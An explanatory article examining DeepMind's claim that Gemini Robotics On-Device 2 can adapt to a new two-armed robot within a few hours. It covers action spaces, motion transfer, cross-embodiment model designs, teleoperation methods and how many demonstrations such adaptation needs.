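# Adapting Gemini Robotics 2 to a new robot body within hours

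## What DeepMind announced, and what "a few hours" refers to

Gemini Robotics 2 is a family of AI models for controlling robots. Google DeepMind, the AI research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, released it on 30 July 2026. DeepMind showed humanoid robots walking, crouching and tidying a room, and reported that it can adapt one of the models to a two-armed robot which that model has never controlled. The adaptation takes "a few hours" and typically uses fewer than 200 training examples.

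The claim comes from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the announcement by DeepMind's head of robotics. She says it worked on three platforms: SO101, a cheap open-source arm that hobbyists can build; Dexmate, a maker of wheeled robots with two arms; and Trossen, a maker of arms for research laboratories.

### Robot bodies and the models that drive them

A typical robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. Its degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, roughly the number of its driven joints. An arm with six joints and a gripper that opens and closes has seven, so a bi-arm (two-armed) robot with such arms has fourteen. The human-like SharpaWave hand in DeepMind's humanoid demonstrations has 22, more than that entire robot. Meares (2025), in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, describes ALOHA,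 a bi-arm robot widely used in laboratories, as a pair of many-jointed metal limbs with pincers for hands.

Software moves such a robot by sending it lists of numbers, usually many times a second. The action space defines how many numbers each list contains and what each number means. The fourth number might set the angle of the left elbow on one robot and the speed at which a wrist turns on another. A third robot might take a position for its gripper and calculate the joint angles itself. The robot sends back camera images and readings of its joint positions. Roboticists call the joint readings proprioception.

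An embodiment is a particular robot body, including its joints, hands or grippers, cameras and other sensors. Two robots that look similar can be different embodiments for the software, because one has its camera ten centimetres higher or its gripper closes when the command value goes up instead of down.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) connects what a robot's cameras record to what its motors do. Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as turning visual information and instructions into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) is the model card, a short data sheet published with a model, for the VLA behind the July claim. It lists text, images and numerical proprioception data as inputs, and robot actions, also in numerical form, as the output.

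In use, a person gives an instruction such as "put the pen in the cup". The model receives that sentence along with the current camera images and joint positions, and computes the next movements. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images and joint readings until the pen is in the cup or the attempt has failed.

A VLA's output therefore only makes sense for the action space it has learned. A model that produces fourteen numbers for one robot cannot control a robot that needs sixteen. If the counts match, the result can be worse, because the second robot will accept the command and make the wrong movement.

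### Why robots have learned one body at a time

Most working robots do not run on VLAs. According to Parada, most of them carry out narrow, repetitive sequences of tasks, either from a program written in advance or under remote control. Programming in advance means storing a series of positions for a specific arm to replay. This works well when every part arrives in the same spot, but fails when a part is a few centimetres off and nobody has planned for it.

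Remote operation, or teleoperation, handles such surprises better because a person steers the robot, often with a hand controller or a second arm whose motion the robot copies. But every robot needs its own operator for as long as it works.

Operators can also use teleoperation to teach a robot. An operator steers the robot through a task, such as folding a cloth, while a computer records the camera images, joint readings and commands at each moment. Each recorded run is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the model to produce commands close to the operator's when given the same images and readings. After enough demonstrations, the model can do the task with the cloth in some positions that no recording contains.

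In July, DeepMind used the word "example", which very probably means a demonstration in this sense. Ars Technica reported in *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud* that On-Device 1, the predecessor DeepMind released in June 2025, could be taught a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

The weakness of this way of teaching is that every recording is specific to one robot body. The images show that robot's grippers from its own cameras, and the commands are in its action space. A laboratory that switches to another make of arm therefore cannot simply reuse its old recordings, and has usually had to collect new ones. Parada calls transferring learned skills between bodies "incredibly difficult" even now. DeepMind credits its progress partly to motion transfer, its name for a technique in which a model learns movements from several types of robot so that they carry over from one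 type to another.

### Three models, and the one that adapts

The July release contained three models, and the largest of the claims about them do not all concern the same one.

Gemini Robotics 2 is the name of both the family and its most capable VLA, the flagship, which controls full humanoids and other bi-arm robots. In one demonstration, a person told Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on a low shelf, and the robot walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it over.

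Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an embodied reasoning model. It interprets the scene, plans the steps of a task and calls a VLA to carry them out, but does not drive the joints itself. It outputs only text, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is the light VLA of the family. It runs on the robot's own computer, so the robot can work without an internet connection or the delay of sending images to a distant server. DeepMind built it from the technology of Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Gemma, Google's line of small models.

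Humanoid robots commonly pair a planner with a VLA, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe tests that show how cleanly the two jobs separate. They ran ER 2 with a VLA on real robots, with a VLA in simulation, and with a human operator in place of the VLA. Because the planner deals in instructions rather than joint angles, it can in principle stay the same when the robot changes, while the VLA has to be adapted to the new body.

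DeepMind's evidence for quick adaptation concerns On-Device 2. Parada gives the number of examples and names the three platforms in her passage on that model. The graphs in Google DeepMind's card compare the success rates of On-Device 2 and On-Device 1 (the share of test runs in which the robot completes the task) on robots that DeepMind introduced only in post-training. Post-training is any training that follows the main, large-scale training, so "new" here means that the model had not been trained on these robots before the adaptation began. Parada reports no comparable test for the flagship.

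Readers of the headlines could easily have missed that the adaptation within hours belongs to On-Device 2, partly because of DeepMind's own marketing. On its page for the whole family, *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind attributes adapting to "any bi-arm robot in just a few hours" to the family, and mentions "complex humanoid bodies" in the same sentence. The trade press also led with the family name. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) introduces Gemini Robotics 2 as a VLA and credits it with both humanoid control and adaptation within hours, then later attributes the adaptation to On-Device 2. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* likewise opens with the family and names the on-device model later.

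These statements are true of the model family as a whole, but they could lead readers to think that the model that walks a humanoid across a room can also adapt to a new humanoid in a few hours. Nothing in DeepMind's July documents supports that, and the On-Device 2 model card lists controlling robots with many degrees of freedom as a known weakness.

Parada (2026) introduced the flagship model's successor on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* promotes the new model as able to control robots "of any shape or size", a phrase that describes the range of bodies but doesn't specify how long adapting to one takes.

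### Hours of what?

DeepMind has worded the "few hours" figure in four ways. Two are in Parada's announcement, and a third is on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. The fourth, on the family page, has no noun after "hours".

| Wording | Where it stands | Most literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a few hours of data" | Parada, list of the three models | Total length of the recordings |
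| "a few hours of adaptation time" | Parada, passage on On-Device 2 | Time from start to finish, or some part of it |
| "a few hours of training" | Google DeepMind, product page | Time that the computers run |
| "in just a few hours" | Google DeepMind, family page | Time from start to finish |

These are different quantities, and a buyer of robots would pay for them separately.

Hours of data are the total length of the demonstrations. The number of examples fits this reading well, since 200 demonstrations in three hours average 54 seconds each, a believable length for a simple tabletop task. Collecting them would take longer than three hours, because someone has to put the objects back after each run and discard failed runs. If resetting the table takes as long as the task, three hours of data would take six hours to collect.

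In machine learning, training time is usually counted from after the data has been recorded, and it depends heavily on the hardware. A job that takes a day on one chip may take a few hours on eight, so an outsider can infer little about how much computing a job required from the hours alone, without the number and type of chips. DeepMind says in the model card that it trained On-Device 2 on TPUs, Google's own machine learning chips, but gives no chip count and no separate figure for the adaptation.

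The most demanding reading of "a few hours" is total elapsed time. This would run from when the new robot is on the bench until it does the task, including mounting the cameras, connecting the control software, recording, computing and testing. All the wordings could describe the same adaptation, whether it fits three hours of recordings and three hours of computing into two or three working days or takes a single afternoon.

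"A few hours" probably refers to the time spent recording demonstrations. The best evidence is in the model card, where DeepMind titles its two graphs a "data scaling evaluation" and plots the success rate against "average hours per task". A data scaling test measures how much a model improves as it receives more data, so these are most naturally hours of demonstrations. This is still an inference, because none of the announcement, the product page and the model card defines the term, and the product page points towards computing time.

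The axis label also includes the words "per task", and it is unclear whether the few hours in the announcement are likewise an average per task or a total for the robot. If they are an average, a robot that must learn six tasks at two hours each needs twelve hours of recordings, whereas a total of a few hours would cover all six. The 200 examples are ambiguous in the same way, because Parada ties them to a new embodiment without stating how many tasks they cover. She also writes "typically", so some adaptations presumably took more, but DeepMind omits that qualification from the product page.

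Press reports did not settle what "a few hours" refers to and mostly repeated the wording reporters were given. SiliconANGLE and The Next Web both described hours of training, while The Robot Report repeated "data" in one place and "adaptation time" in another.

On any of these readings, the few hours refer only to what DeepMind adds to a base model (the VLA before any training on the new robot) and exclude the large-scale training that produced that model.

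### Which robots, and who can try it

The heading above Parada's passage on adaptation advertises fast on-device models "for any robot", but the passage itself covers only new bi-arm robots. The narrower claim is the better guide because it matches the model card, where DeepMind describes On-Device 2 as a general base for tasks on bi-arm robots. The model's evaluation mainly covered standing robots handling objects with two arms, and DeepMind excluded the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control from its scope. The claim therefore doesn't extend to four-legged robots, walking humanoids or single arms on a factory line, although a single arm might well be an easier case.

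Parada claims that the method works for bi-arm robots even when the new robot has a drastically different shape, different sensors and different degrees of freedom. Three platforms are limited evidence for a claim about "any bi-arm robot". Google DeepMind is more careful on its robot safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, where it invites readers to apply to test its models and reminds them that it has not tried these on every make or model of robot.

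Few outsiders can check the claim. Developers can use ER 2 through Google's programming interface and its AI Studio website, and it is in private preview on Google's enterprise platform. But DeepMind released both VLAs only to early-access partners. According to its model card, On-Device 2 is limited to "trusted testers", people and organisations DeepMind has admitted. The Next Web put the number of trusted testers at more than 100. Others can join a waitlist, The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

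Access to On-Device 1 began on similar terms in June 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) offered selected testers the model and a software kit for adapting it to their own needs. The only model in the July family that any developer can use is the planner, which does not control a robot's joints, so anyone who wants to time the adaptation of a new robot first needs DeepMind's permission.

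## Why skills learned on one robot can carry over to another

A base model's training on other robots helps on a new body only if the model has learned skills, such as picking up a cup, in a form that does not depend on a particular arm.

### What breaks when the body changes

Suppose a model has learned to reach for a cup with a five-joint arm. From the base outwards, the joints swivel the whole arm, raise the upper arm, bend the elbow, tilt the wrist and roll the wrist, so the third number in each command sets the elbow. A typical seven-joint arm has an extra joint before the elbow that rolls the upper arm about its length, so its elbow comes fourth. If an engineer adds two zeros to the end of the old command and sends it to the new arm, the elbow value rolls the upper arm, the wrist-tilt value bends the elbow, and the gripper ends up far from the cup.

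Putting the numbers in the right order solves only part of the problem, because arms also differ in length. Suppose the small robot's upper arm and forearm are each 20 centimetres long, and the arm reaches the cup with its elbow at a right angle. The wrist is then √(20² + 20²), or about 28, centimetres from the shoulder. On an arm with 30-centimetre segments, the same right angle puts the wrist about 42 centimetres away, well past the cup. To reach the cup, the longer arm has to bend its elbow to an angle of about 56 degrees.

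The two arms also differ in how many ways they can reach the cup. Describing a gripper's position and orientation takes six numbers, three for each. The small arm's five joints cannot produce every combination, so it cannot approach the cup from some angles. The seven-joint arm has one joint to spare, so its elbow can swing up or down while the gripper stays on the cup. Many different commands are therefore correct for the same reach, and recordings from the five-joint arm don't show which to prefer. Humanoids have even more spare joints. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists seven joints per arm and three at the waist for the 29-joint version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Bending at the waist can extend the G1's reach, but only in postures that its feet can support.

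Cameras and motors also differ between robots. If one robot's camera is on its wrist and another's is on a mast, the same cup appears at a different size and in a different part of the image, next to a gripper that is in none of the training images. An arm whose motors have loose gears reaches its target late or sags under load, so a command to close the gripper that was well timed on one arm can come too early on another.

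Small differences between robots can make a model useless. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) tested openly released VLAs on three single-arm robots that were missing from the models' training data. Every model scored zero. One of them, π0.5-DROID, had done well on a Franka arm with the setup it was trained for, but failed on another Franka arm with a different gripper and wrist camera.

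*PointPilot* (2026) suggests that a model's success rate falls further when the new robot looks less like the old one. In simulation, the success rate of X-VLA, an openly released VLA, fell by 11.4 percentage points when it moved from ALOHA to ARX arms, and by 64.7 points on Piper arms, which look less like ALOHA's. It had not trained on either new arm. The averages cover seven or eight tasks with 100 trials each. The paper's own model predicts how the object should move through space, and a geometric calculation turns that motion into commands for each arm. Its success rate fell by 10.4 points on ARX and 16.6 on Piper. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to appearance, but a model that plans the object's motion should be less sensitive to what the arm looks like.

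### What training on several robots adds

Much of picking up a cup is the same for every robot arm. The model has to locate the cup, choose where to grip it, approach from a clear side, close the gripper and lift. The arms differ mainly in the commands needed to produce those movements.

A model trained on a single robot can mix what it learns about a task with what it learns about that robot's body, because on that robot a cup in a given spot always goes with much the same joint angles. Once the training data includes a second robot, relying on that match produces errors. Training then favours internal features that work for both robots and confines the differences to as small a part of the calculation as possible. If only the first robot's recordings include opening a drawer, the second robot may still be able to open one, because the model can combine the drawer-opening movement with what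 it has learned about converting movements into the second robot's joint angles.

Different robots move in some similar ways. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes first training a VLA's movement-producing part on recorded motions from several robots, without images or instructions, and then connecting it to vision and language. Across 13 tasks, the resulting models learned faster and succeeded more often than models without this first stage, and the advantage was especially large on real robots with little data. One would expect this if the rhythm of speeding up, slowing down and closing a gripper is similar across arms.

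However, few robot bodies are available for training. Zha and colleagues note that even Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, covers only a few dozen types of robot. Adding a new body costs more than adding a new task or room because it requires buying and maintaining hardware.

### What DeepMind has disclosed about motion transfer

DeepMind trained its own model on data from three robot bodies. The fullest account of that model, the VLA whose technology On-Device 2 reuses, is the Gemini Robotics Team's (2025) technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. The robot data covered thousands of tasks and came from ALOHA, a pair of Franka research arms ("bi-arm Franka") and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. The training data also included public text, images and video. The team gives no hours or numbers of demonstrations for any of the robots, and says only that the dataset was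 large for ALOHA, moderate for the Franka arms and scarce for Apollo.

As a result, one set of trained weights could control all three robots without further training on any of them. On-Device 1 had needed a separate set for each robot.

The team discloses very little about motion transfer itself. It calls the technique a training recipe that goes with a new model architecture, and credits the combination with "a unified understanding of motions and the effects of physical interactions". It also says the technique aligns the different robots and extracts what they have in common. It does not explain what the model aligns, how the model represents movements internally, or what errors the training penalises. An outside laboratory therefore cannot reproduce motion transfer or predict which new robots it would suit.

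One clue is the team's statement, in the closing discussion, that its architectural changes already allow the model to learn from videos of people that have no action labels. These videos contain no joint angles, so to learn movement from them, a model needs some internal description of motion that doesn't depend on any robot's commands.

Several published models compress a robot's movements and the changes in its camera image into one shared set of codes. *XR-1* (2025) is one example. *UniT* (2026) does the same for people and humanoids, and is trained to reconstruct both the images and the movements from the codes. Motion transfer may well be related to these methods, but DeepMind has not confirmed it.

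Parada wrote in July that On-Device 2 is "natively multi-embodiment" and inherits motion transfer from Gemini Robotics 1.5. The experiments on that older, larger model are therefore the closest public evidence of what motion transfer contributes.

### One robot's data against three

To find out where the improvement came from, the Gemini Robotics Team trained three versions of the model. The first learned from one robot's data, the second from all three robots' data without motion transfer, and the third from all three robots' data with motion transfer.

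The team tested the versions on each robot with familiar tasks and with four kinds of variation: changed surroundings, reworded instructions, movements the model had to adjust or recombine, and entirely new tasks. The ALOHA set was the largest, with 20 familiar tasks and 85 variations. On each robot, the team alternated between the versions at the same workstation, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper would affect them all alike. The main measure was a progress score from 0 to 1, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

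Data from other robots generally raised the scores, and motion transfer raised them further on all three robots. The team shows the size of these gains only in bar charts and gives no figures for them in the text.

The second step of the comparison is more informative than the first. Going from one robot to three adds a variety of bodies but also a lot of data, so some of the gain may come from having more recordings. Between the second and third versions, the team changed only the training recipe, and both versions learned from all three robots.

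Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, gives scores for the finished version of the model. It scored 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 with changed surroundings, 0.76 with reworded instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when it had to adjust its movements. The page doesn't name the robot, but it was almost certainly ALOHA, because the chart includes the original Gemini Robotics model, and the technical report makes that comparison only on ALOHA. The lowest score was for adjusting movements, the ability that depends most on the body, even though ALOHA had the most data.

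### Tasks from another robot's recordings

The more direct test of transfer was zero-shot. For each robot, the team looked for skills that were in another robot's data but not in its own, then asked the robot to perform them without further training.

| Robot under test | Source of the task's training data | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Bi-arm Franka | 10 | Hang tape on a wall hook, unplug a USB cable |
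| Bi-arm Franka | ALOHA or Apollo | 11 | Open a drawer by its knob, put socks in a bag |
| Apollo | ALOHA | 7 | Push a door aside, wipe a pear with a towel |

The wall hook illustrates the difference between the two robots' training data. ALOHA's recordings mostly show work on a table top, with little vertical movement, while the Franka recordings include work on a vertical panel of tools. According to the team, a model trained only on ALOHA data cannot do these tasks.

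With partial credit, a robot scored 0.8 for carrying the tape towards the hook and 0.9 for trying to hang it and failing, so the average could be high even if no robot ever hung the tape. The team therefore also reported success rates for this test, and found that the transfer led to finished tasks, not just partial progress.

Models trained on data from only one robot did poorly in every case. Adding recordings from the other robots and using motion transfer worked much better, but how much each helped varied by robot. On ALOHA, which already had plenty of data, the other robots' recordings did little until motion transfer was added. The Franka arms benefited from both. Apollo, which had the least data, gained the most from the other robots' recordings, but motion transfer helped it less than it helped the others. The team suspects that motion transfer aligns robots less well when their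 bodies are very different.

That explanation is plausible, but three robots are too few to test it. Apollo had both the least data and the most unusual body, so either could be the reason that motion transfer helped it less. This matters for the July claim because a new bi-arm robot is built much like ALOHA and the Franka arms but has no data at all. Motion transfer should help it a good deal if the build matters more, but if the amount of data matters more, the benefit is more likely to resemble Apollo's.

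The tests also covered fewer transfers between robots than DeepMind's publicity implied. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, wrote that tasks presented only to ALOHA during training also work on Apollo and the Franka arms, "and vice versa". But the benchmark has no tasks that ALOHA could have learned only from Apollo, or that Apollo could have learned only from the Franka arms.

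A larger limitation is that all three robots were in the training data. The model had learned from a large dataset how ALOHA's joints, cameras and grippers behave before ALOHA hung up a roll of tape. The experiments therefore show that a robot already in the training data can perform a task that is new to it. On-Device 2 has to work on an unfamiliar robot, although it gets demonstrations to help.

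### Fitting different bodies into one model

Before a model can learn from several robots, its developers have to decide how to handle the robots' different action spaces. Openly documented VLAs mostly use one of four designs or a combination of them. The table shows how each design handles the five-joint and seven-joint arms from the earlier example, leaving out the grippers.

| Design | Output for the five-joint arm | Output for the seven-joint arm |
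|---|---|---|
| Padded vector | Five joint angles and two filler values | Seven joint angles |
| Separate layers | Five joint angles from this arm's own layer | Seven joint angles from a different layer |
| Learned prompt | Format as in one of the other designs; the input includes this arm's prompt | Same format; the input includes the other arm's prompt |
| Shared hand position | Six numbers for the gripper's movement and rotation | Six numbers with the same meaning |

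**Padded vectors.** The simplest solution is a list long enough for the most complicated robot, in which simpler robots fill the unused places with zeros. The trouble starts in training, which typically adds up the squared differences between the predicted numbers p and the recorded numbers r. For the five-joint arm, the sum is

(p₁ − r₁)² + (p₂ − r₂)² + … + (p₅ − r₅)² + p₆² + p₇²

The last two terms are unrelated to the reach, and they push the model towards zeros in two places that the seven-joint arm needs. *Green-VLA* (2026) criticises this as an artefact of padding that hinders learning across robots. Its list has 64 places, each with a fixed physical meaning, and a mask leaves the places a robot doesn't use out of the sum. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) groups its places by body part, with groups for arms, grippers, many-fingered hands, torso and head. The G1 humanoid uses 14 of the 40 places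 for hands.

A masked list lets robots share whatever they have in common within a single model, but somebody has to decide which joints correspond. The third joint of the five-joint arm and the fourth of the seven-joint arm are both elbows, but the same reach took 90 degrees on one arm and 56 on the other. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) therefore shares only the gripper's places in the list and gives arm joints that don't match their own places.

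Developers can also avoid matching one robot's joints to another's by giving each robot its own input layer for joint readings and its own output layer for commands, with a large shared network in between. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a 2025 review, describes an early example, CrossFormer, which has different output layers for single arms, pairs of arms, four-legged robots and navigation.

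Giving each robot its own layers, connected to a shared network, works for practically any body. *Beyond Data Scaling* objects that this hides the structure common to different robots' movements in layers that only one robot uses. Another drawback is that a new robot's layers start out untrained, so the first demonstrations have to teach them how the shared network's signals correspond to that robot's motors.

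A compromise is to have the shared network choose from a common set of movements, with only the final translation specific to each robot. UniAct, also in the review, uses a fixed set of elementary actions. *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot hands, whose shapes differ so much that matching them joint by joint is impractical. The model learns a shared space of movements without anyone labelling which finger positions correspond.

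A **learned prompt** is a short series of numbers that the model receives along with the images and the instruction, and it indicates which robot the model is controlling. Its values are set during training, so nobody has to describe the robot by hand. X-VLA introduced the approach, and *X-DiffVLA* (2026) adopted it to handle the differences between several grippers and hands. Each robot adds only a few numbers of its own and shares the rest of the model with the other robots.

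X-VLA has no prompt for a robot it wasn't trained on, and no basis for generating one. It was among the models that scored zero on the three new arms in the tests by Zha and colleagues. These tests are a harsh way to judge X-VLA, which is designed to use some data from each robot, but they show that prompts for familiar robots help little with an unfamiliar one.

In a shared hand position design, the model outputs where the gripper should move and how it should turn, and each robot's own software calculates the joint angles. In the cup example, both arms receive the same command, such as to move the gripper 5 centimetres forward. The model therefore doesn't have to learn the differences in joint order and arm length.

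In exchange, the model loses control of the elbow on the seven-joint arm, which matters in a crowded space, and it can command positions that the five-joint arm cannot reach. Fingers and legs have to be handled separately.

Using hand-position commands is also not enough for transfer to a new body, since some of the models that scored zero in Zha and colleagues' tests used them. The team's own model, LAP-3B, uses them too, but the researchers trained its vision and language part to predict movements in words, such as "move forward 5 cm". A program derived these descriptions from the recordings. A smaller component produces the exact movements 25 times a second. On the three unseen arms, with two tasks per arm and 20 trials per task, LAP-3B succeeded in over half of the trials on average. That was about twice the rate of the best comparison model, which had the same architecture and training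 data but did not learn from descriptions in words.

The result suggests that how a model represents movement internally matters more than the format of its commands. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion with a different method in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*. They added descriptions of behaviour that look alike on different robots, and found the traced path of the hand particularly helpful. With these descriptions, real robots running models pre-trained on simulated data got 28% further in their tasks.

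*CLIFT* (2026) ran Gemini Robotics On-Device on a G1 humanoid. The model outputs target angles for the arm and hand joints, along with a walking speed and a heading, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. DeepMind's on-device models are therefore not limited to outputting hand positions. DeepMind has not disclosed whether they use padding, separate layers, prompts or something else to handle different robots.

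### What is left for adaptation

Whatever its design, a model has not been trained on the new robot's camera view, gripper shape or motor delay. It also has to learn how its commands move the new arm's joints, unless it outputs hand positions.

Demonstrations on the new robot supply this missing experience. They don't have to teach the model what a cup is or that a gripper should open before it closes. This is the best available explanation of how fewer than 200 examples could be enough, but it is an inference. DeepMind hasn't published a version of On-Device 2 without motion transfer, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the quick adaptation comes from motion transfer and how much from a better base model.

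The number of demonstrations a robot needs also depends on the task. LAP-3B could pick things up and put them down on a new arm with no demonstrations, but it needed training on the specific robot to hang a roll of tape on a rack or fold a towel. Google DeepMind lists tasks unlike those in the training data as a weakness of On-Device 2. If no robot in DeepMind's data has done anything like the task, the demonstrations have to teach the model the movement as well as how to control the new body.

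## Preparing the new robot and recording demonstrations

Before anyone can record demonstrations, the new robot has to be compatible with the model, exchange data with the model's software and respond well to a person steering it. Google DeepMind has published some of the software for this work as the *Safari SDK*, but the up-to-date user guide goes to trusted testers, according to the SDK's public page. Most of the practical detail below therefore comes from openly documented robots and models, and DeepMind's own procedure may differ.

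### Checking that the robot suits the model

The robot should have two arms and a modest number of degrees of freedom, although Google DeepMind sets no exact limit in the model card. Two arms with simple grippers have around 14 degrees of freedom in total and are close to the ALOHA robots in DeepMind's earlier training data. Two hands with 22 joints each are probably a poor choice because they would add 44 degrees of freedom to those of the arms.

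The cameras need to show everything that matters for the task. In its tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, Hugging Face, the company behind the open-source robot learning library LeRobot, gives the rule of thumb that a person should be able to do the task while looking only at the camera images. If the operator has to lean over the table to see whether the gripper is around the handle, the model won't have that information.

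Ordinary cameras can be enough to record demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) used two with a single SO101 arm, one facing the table and one on the gripper. Both recorded at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames per second.

Steering the robot through the task by hand is also a good test of the arm. If a practised operator cannot insert a plug because the arm sags under its weight, the model will have no successful demonstrations to learn from.

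### Connecting cameras, joints and commands

The software has to receive images and joint readings from the robot and send commands back. For two SO101 arms, each with five joints and a gripper, a joint-angle command contains twelve numbers. An engineer has to specify which motor each number controls, what units it uses, and which direction is positive.

Google DeepMind launched its software development kit (SDK) for this purpose alongside On-Device 1 (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*). The public package includes code for logging robot data and exchanging data with a running model. Its command-line tool can upload recordings, show statistics on them and request a training job. Anyone can install the package, but the company restricts most of its functions to trusted testers.

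The SDK also has an "embodiments" folder of hardware-specific interfaces that connect a robot to an agent, a program that talks with the user and calls the robot's abilities as tools. These interfaces are closer to the ER model's work than to the VLA's joint-by-joint control. The worked examples are for ALOHA. Neither the SDK page nor the model card specifies how many cameras On-Device 2 needs or how often it needs joint readings.

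This route sends recordings to DeepMind's data service before training starts. On-Device 2 can run without an internet connection, but a company that adapts it with these tools has to upload images of its workplace.

Testers of On-Device 1 could also try the model in MuJoCo, DeepMind's physics simulator. A simulator is a good place to find a reversed joint or a wrong unit, because mistakes there don't damage the physical robot. To simulate a new robot, somebody first has to supply a virtual copy with the right joints and dimensions.

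Seeed Studio's open instructions for the SO101, *Getting Started with SO-ARM100 and SO-ARM101 Robotic Arms in LeRobot*, describe the physical work in more detail. The builder gives each motor an ID number, assembles the arms, calibrates them, checks that one arm follows the other, and then connects the cameras.

Calibration links each motor's reading to a known joint position. LeRobot stores the result under a name the user chooses for the robot, and Hugging Face advises using the same name for steering, recording and testing. If the name changes, the software could load a different calibration, and the same command would then move the arm to a different position.

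A quick check is to record one run, return the objects to their starting positions and have the robot replay the recorded commands. If the gripper no longer reaches the object, the fault is in the hardware, the calibration or the connection, because no model is involved yet.

### Choosing tasks and writing the instructions

A sensible first task is similar to one that other robots have already done. Hugging Face suggests picking up an object from several places and putting it in a bin. Folding a towel with two arms is harder, because the arms have to coordinate and the cloth lies differently each time.

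Each task needs an instruction, which the software stores with the recordings. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes an SO101 app in which the user enters a task description and the number and length of the runs before recording. Cowling's instruction named the green ball to pick up, the basket to put it in and the two red balls to ignore. He used the same sentence in training and testing for the models that take language input.

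If the robot will learn several tasks, their instructions have to differ enough for the model to distinguish them. For example, "Tidy the table" is a poor label to use for both putting a pen in a cup and putting a cup on a shelf. Success also has to be defined before recording begins. In Cowling's tests, the ball had to be in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at the end counted as a failure.

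### Leader arms, virtual-reality controllers and hand-held grippers

A leader arm is a second arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot copies its joint angles. If the two arms have the same joints, the operator can feel when the robot is near the end of its range. A two-armed robot needs two leaders, and a robot with an unusual shape needs either leaders built for it or software that translates the leader's movements into its own.

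Operators usually work quickly with leader arms. In *U-ARM* (2025), a very cheap leader arm cut operating time by 39% compared with a Joycon, a small hand-held game controller. It did worse on precise tasks, such as stacking cans.

The operator can move a tracked virtual-reality controller through the air while software calculates the joint angles that bring the robot's gripper to the matching position. The same controller works for many robots, which helps when the robot is new and nobody makes a leader for it. However, the operator gets no physical warning when the arm approaches a joint limit or an obstacle.

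*KUKAloha* (2026) compares control methods for a large construction arm. With virtual or augmented reality, operators completed 35% of trials and had collisions in 55%. With a leader arm, they completed 60%, taking about 78 seconds each. A button-operated control panel was the most reliable method, at 85%, but took about 259 seconds. Even if every run succeeded, 200 demonstrations would take more than 14 hours with the panel, compared with just over four with the leader arm. The best compromise between speed and reliability was a leader arm with automatic alignment, which had an 80% completion rate and took 44 seconds. A construction arm is very different from a pair of table-top arms, so the ranking is more useful than the exact rates.

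A person can record demonstrations without the robot present by doing the task with a hand-held or worn gripper fitted with a camera and position sensors. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built worn grippers, leader arms and virtual-reality control for their wheeled two-armed robot. Models trained on recordings from the worn grippers got 82.0% of the way through three tasks on average, and models trained on teleoperated recordings got 78.7% of the way through three other tasks. Because the tasks differed, these figures don't show which method is better, but they do show that recordings made without the robot can teach it useful skills.

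With some hand-held devices, users can't feel how hard the gripper is pressing. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a scissor-like device that transmits the force on the object to the user's hands. On four tasks involving firm contact, collecting demonstrations with it was about 29% more efficient than with the best rival hand-held device. Using it to steer a robot gave a gain of about 18% over the best rival for teleoperation.

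Recordings made without the robot are difficult to use afterwards because they contain none of its joint readings. Tao and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the worn gripper and the robot the same finger shape and wrist-camera position. On-Device 2 takes joint readings as an input, so its developers would have to calculate them from the hand's path and discard movements the robot cannot make. DeepMind has not said which of these methods it used for its examples. If a new bi-arm robot has a matching pair of leaders, using them is the simplest choice.

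### How many demonstrations, and how different from each other

How much each extra demonstration helps depends heavily on the model. Cowling recorded one pick-and-place task on an SO101 arm and trained several models on increasingly large subsets of the recordings. The table compares ACT, a small model with no pretraining on robot data, with π0.5, an openly released VLA pretrained on data from many robots. The π0.5 results are from the better of the two training methods Cowling tried.

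| Demonstrations | ACT, successes in 40 runs | π0.5, successes in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

Earlier training on other robots helped most when there were few demonstrations. π0.5 did about as well with 25 demonstrations as with more, reaching the ball in 37 or 38 of every 40 runs but often losing it while grasping.

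Cowling's study suggests that 200 examples may be more than a single simple task needs, but it doesn't establish that 25 are enough. Cowling kept the number of training steps the same throughout, so each model went over the larger sets fewer times, and the plateau may partly reflect too little training. The study also covers only one arm, one task and one operator.

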